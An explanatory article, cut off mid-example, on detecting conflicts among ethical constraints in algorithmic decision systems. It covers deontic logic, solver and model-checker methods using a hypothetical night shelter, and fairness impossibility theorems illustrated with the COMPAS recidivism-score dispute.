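# Detecting conflicts among ethical constraints in algorithmic decision systems

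## What it means for ethical constraints to conflict

An algorithmic decision system is a computer program that makes decisions about people or prepares them for an official, such as who gets a loan, whose welfare application an inspector checks, or when a care robot calls a nurse. Laws, professional codes and the organisations that run these systems usually impose several ethical rules at once, and sometimes a system cannot obey them all, however it is run. Logicians, statisticians and software engineers have methods for finding these conflicts before a system goes into use, based on a fairly exact idea of what a conflict is.

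Take a made-up case. A city runs a night shelter with 40 beds, and a program at the door decides who gets in. The city has set three rules:

- the cold-night rule: when it is freezing, the program admits everyone who asks for a bed;
- the fire limit: no more than 40 people stay in the building;
- the no-eviction rule: nobody who has a bed has to give it up before morning.

Few people would object to any of these rules, but they conflict when someone asks to come in on a freezing night with all 40 beds taken. If the program admits the newcomer, it must either let 41 people sleep in the building or send a guest out into the cold. If it turns the newcomer away, it breaks the cold-night rule. The program can keep any two of the rules, but not all three.

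So comparing rules in pairs would not have found this clash. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues surveyed methods for software agents that act under shared norms. They say two norms conflict when fulfilling one violates the other. Every detection method in their survey handles only conflicts between two norms.

### Three kinds of conflict

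A constraint is a rule that every acceptable behaviour or decision of the system must satisfy. A set of constraints is consistent if at least one possible behaviour satisfies all of them. The shelter's rules are consistent by this definition, since the program satisfies all three on a mild night or when there are 30 guests.

The shelter has a situational conflict, one that arises only in some situations the system can reach. Such conflicts can be invisible in the text of the rules. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, give the example of a driver who must pay £3 at a parking spot's meter. In one district, the meter takes only cash. Suppose the government later bans cash payments. Neither rule mentions the other, and in most districts a driver can obey both, but in that district nobody can. Santos and colleagues would call this an indirect conflict,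 meaning one that a checker can find only with information about the world as well as the norms. A checker can find a direct conflict, where one norm requires an act that another forbids, by comparing the norms alone.

An inevitable conflict is worse. It occurs when a rule can never come into play without that rule or another being broken. Suppose the city adds two rules to the shelter's list. The program must show anyone it turns away the night's guest list, as proof that the shelter is full, and it must never show the guest list to anyone but staff. Every refusal now breaks a rule. Yet the longer list is still consistent, because the program breaks no rules in a winter without refusals, so a check for consistency alone would miss the conflict. The same defect can be much harder to find in rules for care robots, which include deadlines and exceptions.

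The remaining kind, statistical conflict, is a clash between group-level criteria that depends on a fact about the population. The city might require that the program's predictions be wrong equally often for two groups of guests, and also that a prediction mean the same thing in both groups. Whether any program can meet both requirements depends on the base rates (the share of each group that has the outcome in question), so nobody could discover the conflict by watching one guest on one night.

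Each kind of conflict requires a different proof. One concrete situation or sequence of events, called a witness, is enough to prove a situational conflict. Proving an inevitable conflict requires an argument that covers every situation in which the rule applies, and proving a statistical conflict requires a calculation about the population.

### Consistent rules can still produce dilemmas

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defined consistency for rules in much the same way in 1980. Her definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, counts rules as consistent if there is at least one possible world where people could obey all of them in every situation that arose there. Marcus was answering a worry that goes back at least to Kant and Mill, who wanted moral theories without dilemmas, perhaps because they thought a theory with dilemmas contradicted itself.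 Under Marcus's definition, a theory can be consistent even if its duties sometimes conflict, as when someone who has promised to meet a student must also help an accident victim.

That is little help to the person in the dilemma, as *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) pointed out. A criminal defence lawyer must keep a client's disclosures secret and must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. The lawyer could honour both duties if clients never lied under oath, but some do. In McConnell's view, a theory that produces dilemmas fails to give guidance because it recommends incompatible actions. This is more awkward for software than for lawyers, who can at least hesitate. The program at the shelter door will do something when the 41st person knocks, and if nobody has decided what it should do, the result may depend on the order of the lines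 in its code.

So a designer needs more than consistency in Marcus's sense. A set of constraints is consistent if, in at least one situation the system can reach, some available behaviour satisfies every constraint. It is free of situational conflict only if this holds in every situation the system can reach. Most of the difficulty of detection comes from having to check all of these situations instead of finding one that works. Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise as rarely as possible.

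McConnell adds that obligations can conflict between people even when no single person faces a dilemma. Suppose two parents have each promised a daughter the same doll, and the only shop in town has one left. Either parent can keep the promise, but they cannot both do so. Two programs that draw on one stock of beds could conflict in the same way, even if each program's rules are consistent when checked alone.

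Bernard Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical consistency* compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. When people notice that two of their beliefs cannot both be true, they have reason to doubt at least one of them. But they can keep two desires after learning that they cannot satisfy both. Williams thought moral conflict was more like a conflict of desires in this respect. The duty a person fails to act on need not have been false, and it can persist as regret. Marcus also held that guilt remains appropriate in a dilemma, according to the summary of the 1980 article on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers.

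Williams traced moral conflicts to the facts rather than to logic. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, explains how Williams applied this to Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice a daughter so that a goddess will let the fleet sail. Williams described the case as two separate duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing, which circumstances have made incompatible, although it looks as if Agamemnon both ought and ought not to kill her. Agamemnon could have fulfilled both duties if the goddess had not held up the fleet. Williams doubted that principles no conceivable world could satisfy together, such as a ban on all blood sports and a duty to hunt foxes, raised any interesting questions of their own.

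Beirlaen thinks a conflict like the foxhunter's could arise only from a guide or body of law that contains explicit inconsistencies. But a rulebook assembled by several departments over several years could easily contain them, so people who write rules for machines cannot be so relaxed about this kind of conflict.

### The logic of "ought"

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Write O(*p*) for "it ought to be that *p*". In ordinary logic, O(*p*) and O(not-*p*) do not contradict each other, because the contradictory of O(*p*) is "it is not the case that O(*p*)", which is a different statement. Standard deontic logic, the best-studied system, excludes the pair all the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains the exclusion in terms of acceptable worlds, those in which everything obligatory happens. O(*p*) is true when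 *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds, and the system assumes that there is at least one. The argument is then short:

1. Suppose that O(*p*) and O(not-*p*) are both true.
2. At least one acceptable world exists. Call it *w*.
3. Since O(*p*) is true, *p* holds in *w*.
4. Since O(not-*p*) is true, not-*p* holds in *w*.
5. No world contains both *p* and not-*p*, so the supposition was wrong.

The argument depends on step 2, which assumes an acceptable world and therefore assumes that somebody could meet all the obligations together. But that is what a person looking for conflicts wants to find out. Removing only this assumption does not help. From O(*p*) and O(not-*p*), the remaining rules yield O(*p* and not-*p*). Since anything follows from a contradiction, they then yield O(*q*) for any *q*, so one pair of conflicting promises makes everything obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

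When duties conflict only because of circumstances, deriving a contradiction takes a few more steps. Suppose a person ought to do *A* and ought to do *B*, but cannot do both. By agglomeration, the principle that separate duties combine into one, the person ought to do *A* and *B* together. But by the principle that "ought" implies "can", it is not the case that the person ought to do *A* and *B* together, because they cannot.

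A philosopher who believes in real dilemmas has to give up one of two principles. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can". Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration, the principle that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Opponents of dilemmas keep both principles and deny that at least one of the conflicting duties was ever real.

Giving up agglomeration also blocks some inferences that seem sound, as Beirlaen shows with an example from John Horty. Smith ought to serve in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to serve in the army. The natural conclusion is that he ought to do alternative service. But deriving it involves first combining the two duties into one, "(army or alternative) and not army", which can't be done without agglomeration. Beirlaen therefore lets duties combine only when they can be fulfilled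 together, which preserves the conclusion about Smith and blocks the contradiction in a dilemma. In *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, Matchett (2011) accepts that this repair captures some of the spirit of Williams's thinking, but objects that even the most sophisticated deontic logic overlooks much of everyday moral reasoning.

Dropping agglomeration does not answer every argument against dilemmas either. If doing *B* rules out doing *A*, then a duty to do *B* seems to imply a duty not to do *A*. Together with the original duty to do *A*, this produces the forbidden pair, a duty to do *A* and a duty not to do *A*, without combining duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the stronger of the two arguments and says it is odd that most of the debate has been about the other.

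A software checker can avoid much of this. It tests whether any behaviour satisfies constraints 1, 2 and 3 together. A negative result shows that no possible behaviour does, not that anybody's ethics is incoherent. Robaldo and Pozzato similarly distinguish conflict from logical inconsistency. If there is a fire inside a building and a sandstorm outside, the duties to leave and to stay conflict, and somebody will violate one of them, but the situation involves no logical contradiction. They also complain that most logics built to tolerate conflicts cannot distinguish a conflict from any other consistent statement. This is a problem for lawmakers who want to remove conflicts, because they need a tool that reports them.

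The philosophical question returns when somebody has to decide what the program should do. Ranking the rules, so that the fire limit always overrides the cold-night rule, for example, resolves some conflicts. Sometimes a ranking is plainly right, as in Plato's example, where preventing harm outweighs the duty to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. But ranking one rule above another can't resolve a rule's conflict with itself. If two people reach the shelter door together on a freezing night when one bed is free, the cold-night rule conflicts with itself, given the other two rules, because it requires admitting each person and only one can be admitted. Philosophers who deny dilemmas would say that the duty was only ever to admit one or the other. That is sensible, but it is a new rule that somebody has to write. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of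 artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, considers both ranking values and reducing them all to one. Either might settle conflicts in theory, but for real decisions Petersen defends accepting that some conflicts have no resolution.

### The fairness criteria, from one table

Petersen also describes conflicts within a single value, which arise when people interpret the same word differently. Fairness in prediction is the best-developed case, because statisticians have expressed these interpretations as formulas.

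Suppose the shelter's program also predicts which guests will still be homeless in six months and flags them for a caseworker. The city follows up 100 guests from each of two groups.

| | Still homeless, flagged | Still homeless, missed | Found a home, flagged | Found a home, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the program wrongly flags, is 20% in both groups (10 of 50 in A and 16 of 80 in B). The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the program misses, is also 20% in both (10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B). The program is therefore fair by the standard of equal error rates.

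The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. It is 80% in group A (40 of 50) but only 50% in group B (16 of 32). A caseworker who trusts all flags equally will misjudge group B, and by this standard the program is unfair.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use the usual three families of criteria for scores:

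- Independence: the scores have the same distribution in both groups. The table fails this, since the program flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B.
- Separation: among people with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. The table passes, because the error rates match.
- Sufficiency: among people with the same score, the same share has the outcome in both groups. The table fails, with 80% against 50% for the people it flags.

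Calibration within groups is a stricter form of sufficiency. In every group, a share *s* of the people given a score of *s* must have the outcome. If a flag counts as a score of 0.8 and no flag as 0.2, the program is calibrated for group A, where 40 of the 50 flagged guests and 10 of the 50 unflagged ones stay homeless, but not for group B.

Could a better program pass everything? Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no score satisfies any two of the three families, unless it is useless or perfect. The table shows why for independence and separation. The share of a group that the program flags is

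base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

where the hit rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the program catches, here 80%. If the hit rate and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, then the difference between the shares flagged is

(difference in base rates) × (hit rate − false positive rate) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18,

which is the gap between 50% and 32%. As long as the base rates differ, the gap closes only if the hit rate equals the false positive rate, and then the flags carry no information.

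Independence and sufficiency conflict for a simpler reason. If the same share of each group receives each score, and people with the same score have the same rate of homelessness in both groups, then the two groups must have the same overall rate of homelessness. Their overall rates differ, so the scores cannot satisfy both constraints.

The remaining pair, separation and sufficiency, is the closest to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. To raise the predictive value for group B to 80% and still correctly flag 16 people, the program could wrongly flag only 4 of the 80 who find homes. Group B's false positive rate would then drop to 5% while group A's stayed at 20%. Only a score that predicts perfectly could satisfy both constraints here.

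This is a conflict in the same sense as the full shelter, except that it arises from a fact about the population rather than a fact about the night. The theorem would not apply if the two groups had equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola have a further result that holds even when the base rates are equal. If the two groups' data differ at all, a program that satisfies every fairness criterion on a finite list still violates some criterion that is not on the list. A city can therefore write a consistent list and follow it exactly without having shown that its program is fair.

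### Solvers, cores and model checkers

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and either finds an assignment of values that makes them all true or proves that none exists. The freezing night with 40 guests needs two yes-or-no variables. Let *a* mean that the program admits the newcomer and *m* that a guest has to leave. The rules become three formulas:

- *a* (the cold-night rule)
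- if *a* then *m* (the fire limit, given a full house)
- not *m* (the no-eviction rule)

A solver might start with the cold-night formula, which makes *a* true. The fire limit then makes *m* true, but the no-eviction rule makes *m* false. No other choice is left to try, so the formulas are unsatisfiable. With two variables, anyone could check the four combinations by hand. Solvers are useful for problems with thousands of variables, where there are far too many combinations to check one by one and the solver has to rule out large blocks at a time. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, so the city could state the fire limit directly as "number of guests ≤ 40".

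If we add a fourth formula requiring the program to log each decision, the set is still unsatisfiable, though logging has nothing to do with the conflict. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together, and it is minimal if removing any one member makes the rest consistent. Here the minimal core is the three original rules. Without the cold-night rule, the program can refuse entry; without the fire limit, it can add a mattress; without the no-eviction rule, it can send somebody home. In a rulebook of two hundred items, the city can use a core of three to identify which three officials need to meet, but not which of them should yield. A large rulebook may also contain several minimal cores, and repairing one leaves the others in place.

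If the user leaves the weather and the number of guests as open variables, the solver can choose a mild night with an empty house and report that the rules are satisfiable. That correctly answers Marcus's question but doesn't help the shelter. To find a situational conflict, the user has to fix the situation in advance or have the solver search for one in which every available behaviour breaks some rule.

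For systems that act over time, it also matters whether a situation in which the rules conflict can ever arise. A model checker explores every reachable state of a model of the system and tests whether a property holds in all of them. For the shelter, a state could consist of the number of guests (0 to 40), whether it is freezing, and whether somebody is at the door, which makes 41 × 2 × 2 = 164 states. The checker starts from an empty shelter and follows every possible event. If it tested whether the program always has a choice that keeps all three rules, it would return a counterexample in which frost sets in at dusk, forty people arrive one after another, and then one more arrives. The frost has to come early, because a cautious program could hold some beds back while the evening was still mild. Once it is freezing, the cold-night rule obliges the program to admit each of the first forty.

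Both tools give exact results only for the model they receive. If the modeller forgets that a church hall next door takes the overflow, the tools report a conflict that doesn't exist in the city. Leaving out a situation that really occurs is more dangerous, because the check then finds no conflict. Each further yes-or-no fact can also double the number of states, so a realistic model soon has too many for a computer to check one by one.

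### Breaking a rule, and having rules that nobody can keep

Whether a system breaks a rule is a separate question from whether all the rules can be kept together, though people often confuse the two. Suppose an inspector finds from the log that 41 people slept in the shelter on 9 January. The program broke the fire limit, but that doesn't show whether the rules conflict. If the 41st guest arrived on a mild night, the program could have turned the person away without breaking any rule, so the fault is in the code. If the night was freezing, no program could have kept all the rules, because turning the person away would have broken another one.

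The remedies differ too. A programmer can fix a program that breaks rules that can all be followed, but when the rules conflict, the programmer can only choose which one to break, and whoever set the rules should make that choice. Robaldo and Pozzato add that it would be wrong to punish someone for an unavoidable violation, so an auditor who stops at the first question may blame the wrong party.

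A model checker can be used to answer either question, which is one reason people confuse them. When given the shelter's actual program, it checks whether that program ever breaks a rule. When given every choice a program could make at the door, it checks whether there is always some way to comply. The shelter's program can fail the first check even if the rules don't conflict.

A record without breaches does not show that the rules are compatible. If a shelter cannot follow all three of its rules when it is full on a freezing night, the rules conflict even before such a night occurs. The shelter may go ten years without a breach only because it has never filled up in freezing weather.

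## The COMPAS risk score: equal error rates against equal predictive value

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants.

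Both sides calculated correctly but applied different group criteria. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could satisfy both criteria in a county where the two groups have different base rates.

### Two readings of the same eight numbers

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if a new offence put them in jail within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag.

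| | Reoffended, flagged | Reoffended, missed | Did not reoffend, flagged | Did not reoffend, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 532 | 805 | 990 |
| White defendants | 505 | 461 | 349 | 1,139 |

ProPublica calculated COMPAS's error rates separately for defendants who reoffended and those who did not. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.85%. For white defendants the rate was 23.45% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS gave a low score to 47.72% of the white defendants who reoffended (461 of 966), compared with 27.99% of the Black defendants who did (532 of 1,901).

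Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, as Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relied on predictive parity. This criterion requires the same positive predictive value in both groups, meaning that the same share of flagged defendants reoffend. ProPublica's own table supports Northpointe's claim fairly well, since 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of flagged white defendants did (505 of 854). Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, argued that calibration was the right test and found that COMPAS passed it.

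ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the product from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that a defendant whom the program wrongly marks as a future criminal would see it very differently. Both calculations are natural, because a judge with a flagged person in court wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how often the program flags such people.

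The parity that Northpointe defended was only approximate, and it covered only the people COMPAS flagged. Among those with low scores, 35% of Black defendants (532 of 1,522) and 29% of white defendants (461 of 1,600) reoffended. This is consistent with the finding of calibration because "low" combines scores 1 to 4. If one group has more 4s and fewer 1s, its low scorers will reoffend more often even when each score corresponds to the same reoffense rate in both groups. Chouldechova makes the same point about flagged defendants, noting that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff.

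Chouldechova also calculates how the difference in error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant a longer sentence than every unflagged one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average gap between Black and white defendants is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With an extra ten months and ProPublica's figures, the gap is 10 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), so Black defendants in this group serve about two months more on average than white defendants. If a flag brought drug treatment or help with housing instead, the same difference in rates would benefit Black defendants.

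### The identity that ties the rates together

Chouldechova's central result follows from the definitions. For a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The group contains *np* people who reoffend. The program flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *np*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. It contains *n*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend. The program flags a share FPR of them, so there are *n*(1 − *p*)FPR wrong flags.
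3. PPV is the share of flags that are correct. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing the count in step 2 by the count in step 1 gives the same ratio, so (1 − *p*)FPR / [*p*(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The Broward County counts give base rates of 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454). Putting each group's figures into the identity returns the rates that ProPublica reported:

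- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The match only confirms the arithmetic, because the identity holds for any table with at least one correct flag. The identity becomes informative when someone tries to choose the rates. Suppose Northpointe rebuilt COMPAS so that PPV was 0.60 and the false negative rate was 0.35 in both groups. The product of the last two factors would then be 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.433 for both groups, but the first factor would still be 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. The false positive rates would therefore have to be about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

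The developer could choose a different rate to leave unequal. Each row of this table uses the same base rates, satisfies two of the equalities and violates the third. In each cell, the figure for Black defendants comes first.

| Equality given up | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 60% / 60% | 35% / 35% | 45% / 28% |
| False negative rate | 60% / 60% | 57% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
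| Predictive value | 69% / 58% | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% |

Better prediction narrows the gaps but does not close them. If both groups had a PPV of 0.90 and a false negative rate of 0.10, the false positive rates would be about 10% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants, a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 17. A Black defendant who does not reoffend would still be 1.6 times as likely to be flagged, because the ratio depends only on the base rates when the other two measures are equal across groups. Moving the cutoff does not close the gaps either. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained when only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

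The identity also helps to assess a mistake in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly. The data set kept reoffenders whose two years were not yet up but dropped non-reoffenders in the same position, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, since each is calculated only from people with the same outcome, but it affects predictive values more. If ProPublica's overall error rates are unchanged, a base rate of 36.2% gives a PPV of about 52% for all defendants together, compared with the published 61%. The correction therefore doesn't undermine ProPublica's main complaint, and it makes the flags look less reliable than either side had said. The conflict also remains, because it depends on a difference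 between the groups' base rates and not on how high they are.

### Giving the prediction table to a solver

Because all of these criteria are equations about a small table, an SMT solver can look for the conflict directly. The unknowns are the four cells of each group's table, written as shares of the group: correct flags (TP), missed reoffenders (FN), wrong flags (FP) and correctly unflagged people (TN). The base rates enter as facts:

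- Black defendants: TP + FN = 0.51 and FP + TN = 0.49
- White defendants: TP + FN = 0.39 and FP + TN = 0.61
- no cell is negative

The three fairness constraints, with *b* and *w* for the two groups, are:

- equal false negative rates: TP*b* / 0.51 = TP*w* / 0.39
- equal false positive rates: FP*b* / 0.49 = FP*w* / 0.61
- equal predictive values: TP*b* × FP*w* = TP*w* × FP*b*

The last line requires the ratio of wrong to correct flags to be the same in both groups. It is multiplied out so that the solver never divides by zero.

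One might expect the answer "unsatisfiable". The solver finds a solution instead, and it is easy to see why. Call the shared hit rate *h* and the shared false positive rate *f*. The constraint on predictive values becomes

0.51*h* × 0.61*f* = 0.39*h* × 0.49*f*,

which simplifies to 0.12 × *h* × *f* = 0. The 0.12 is the difference between the base rates. Since it is not zero, either *h* or *f* must be.

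The solver may first return a program that flags nobody, which satisfies the multiplied-out equation even though its predictive value is undefined. If the user then requires the program to flag somebody, the solver can set *f* to 0 and *h* to, say, 0.5. This program flags half of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else. In both groups, its PPV is 100%, its false positive rate is 0% and its false negative rate is 50%, so it satisfies every constraint on the list without predicting perfectly.

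For these three rates, the criteria are incompatible unless the program makes no correct flags or no wrong ones, as Matsui Smola and Smola state in an appendix. People often summarise the COMPAS results by saying that the criteria conflict unless prediction is perfect, which is wrong for these rates. Chouldechova's statement that an instrument with equal predictive values cannot also have equal error rates needs an exception for these cases.

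To prove a conflict, the user has to rule out both cases by requiring at least one correct flag and at least one wrong flag. Requiring a wrong flag is better read as a factual assumption than as an ethical constraint, since any risk score a court could use will wrongly flag somebody. With both requirements in place and the base rates fixed, the three equalities form a minimal unsatisfiable core, because dropping any one of them allows a solution like those in the table above.

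If the user enters numbers of people instead of shares, the solver reports a conflict caused only by rounding. The Broward data contain 1,901 Black and 966 white reoffenders. Because these numbers have no common factor, whole people can produce exactly equal false negative rates only at 0% or 100%. The solver does not use questionnaires or criminal records, so a solution shows that the arithmetic allows a table, not that anyone could build a program that produces it.

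With the program that catches half the reoffenders, unflagged people still reoffend at different rates in the two groups, 34% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants. If the user also requires these rates to be equal, the same algebra shows that *h* = 1 or *f* = 1. Combined with the earlier result, this leaves only a program that predicts perfectly and one that flags exactly the wrong people.

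### The theorem for calibrated scores

A calibrated score has to be right about people at every level, including the lowest, so it leaves no room for the program that flags only half the reoffenders. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are meant as probabilities between 0 and 1 and imposed three conditions:

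- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions generalise equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Their proof is short:

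1. Take a group with base rate *p*. By calibration, if 100 of its members have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them reoffend. Their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every score, so the sum of all the scores in the group equals its number of reoffenders, and the average score is *p*.
2. Let *x* be the average score of the group's non-reoffenders and *y* that of its reoffenders. The average over everyone is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.
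3. Rearranging gives *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).
4. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, then *p*/(1 − *p*) differs as well, and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − *y* = 0. Then *x* = 0 too.
5. No score is above 1 or below 0. An average of 1 therefore means that every reoffender scored 1, and an average of 0 means that every non-reoffender scored 0. The prediction is perfect.

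The equation in step 3 looks like Chouldechova's identity, with *x* in place of the false positive rate and 1 − *y* in place of the false negative rate. But Chouldechova's identity has an extra factor, (1 − PPV)/PPV, which is zero when every flag is correct, so a program can miss people without wrongly flagging anyone. In step 3, the two kinds of error rise and fall together, because a reoffender whom the score misses must have a score below 1, and calibration then gives some non-reoffenders a score between 0 and 1.

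If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same number, the base rate, though this would not help a court distinguish between defendants. The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including a judge's private estimates and software, whether or not the software uses race. More data about each type of defendant would not resolve the conflict unless it made prediction perfect, because the theorem holds even for a program that knows the exact share of reoffenders among people with any given set of answers. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version for scores that meet the conditions only approximately, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the remaining gaps must be.

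COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so strict calibration does not apply to them. Flores and colleagues tested what Chouldechova calls calibration, which requires that a score of 7, for example, go with the same rate of reoffending in both groups. This criterion is sufficiency, and it conflicts with separation for nearly the same reason that strict calibration does. If the scores satisfied both sufficiency and separation, each score could be replaced by the share of people with that score who reoffend. Sufficiency makes this share the same for both groups, so the new scores are calibrated within groups. Separation means that reoffenders in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, as do non-reoffenders, and this remains true of the new scores. The new scores therefore meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions and must be perfect.

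Independence conflicts with both of these criteria here, as it did at the shelter. COMPAS clearly fails it, flagging 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Nobody in the 2016 dispute gave this gap much attention. Chouldechova thinks independence suits hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

All these results take the recorded outcomes as given. ProPublica's records show who went back to jail, not who committed another crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The criteria would still conflict on the arrest data, but they might conflict less, or not at all, on data about what people did.

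### Checking the rules one at a time

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, used a solver on COMPAS for a different purpose. They wrote five ethical properties for COMPAS and five for a loan-approval program, using a logic that combines deontic operators with temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually". They then checked each property against a data set with Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

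| | COMPAS | Result | Loan program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | It may assess people who have prior offences | Satisfied | Every applicant gets a decision | Satisfied |
| b | It must assess people without using sensitive attributes | Not satisfied | It approves applicants whose credit score or income is high enough | Satisfied |
| c | It must not label people recidivists because of sensitive attributes | Not satisfied | Applicants with similar finances get the same decision | Not satisfied |
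| d | It must not label people recidivists if they have no prior offences | Not satisfied | It must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| e | People it labels recidivists can eventually appeal | Satisfied | Rejected applicants can eventually appeal | Satisfied |

Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, because an ethical system would satisfy all five of its properties. They add that the results illustrate the method and are not claims about the systems in use.

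The results are weak evidence even about the data sets, because they depend heavily on which column of data each symbol refers to. In the COMPAS check, the symbol for "the system assesses this person" refers to the column that records whether the person reoffended. Property b then requires that every defendant who is not African-American reoffended. Almost any data set would fail this, whether or not the program used race. Priya and Rao describe a counterexample with an outcome of 1 and a risk score of 1, which appears to be an ordinary case of someone who reoffended despite a low risk score.

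Some of the passes were also certain in advance. Property a for loans is that the program either approves the applicant or does not, which is true of any record. For property e, the algorithm fills in the symbol for "can appeal" from the column of rejections, so every rejected applicant can appeal by definition.

Even with a perfect encoding, these checks of recorded decisions would not show whether the properties are compatible. To look for a conflict, the user would have to leave the decisions unknown and have the solver search for a set of decisions that satisfies all five properties at once. For COMPAS such a set would exist, at least if the properties are read literally, because a program that assessed everyone without looking at race and labelled nobody a recidivist would satisfy all five. The three failures would then be violations by one program, not evidence that the properties conflict.

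Checking the loan rules together can reveal a conflict that no test of a single property would. Suppose the bank must approve anyone with a credit score of 650, and that scores within 10 points of each other count as similar if incomes are close. Property b requires the bank to approve an applicant with 652. Property c then requires it to approve a similar applicant with 645, then one with 636, and so on down for as long as there are applicants close enough together. The two rules are consistent, but in a large enough pool they oblige the bank to lend to nearly everybody. If the bank also has a rule against lending to anyone below 500, the three rules conflict.

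None of the five COMPAS properties compares error rates or predictive values between groups, so this check could not have found the 2016 conflict either. Priya and Rao acknowledge that definitions of fairness are often incompatible and leave conflicting definitions to future work.

### Are equal error rates a requirement of fairness?

The solver reports a conflict because somebody gave it both criteria as constraints. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that, of the criteria in the COMPAS debate, only calibration within groups is plausibly a requirement of fairness. If he is right, the theorems are true but do not show a conflict between requirements of fairness.

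Hedden imagines a group of people who each receive a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it. The people are divided between two rooms. A program uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%, regardless of the room. The program uses the best information anyone could have and treats every coin alike, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anybody.

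The following numbers, which are not Hedden's, show what happens to the criteria. Each room has 20 people, each with one coin. In room A, ten people have coins with a 90% chance of landing heads, and the other ten have coins with a 10% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% for ten people and 40% for the other ten. About ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

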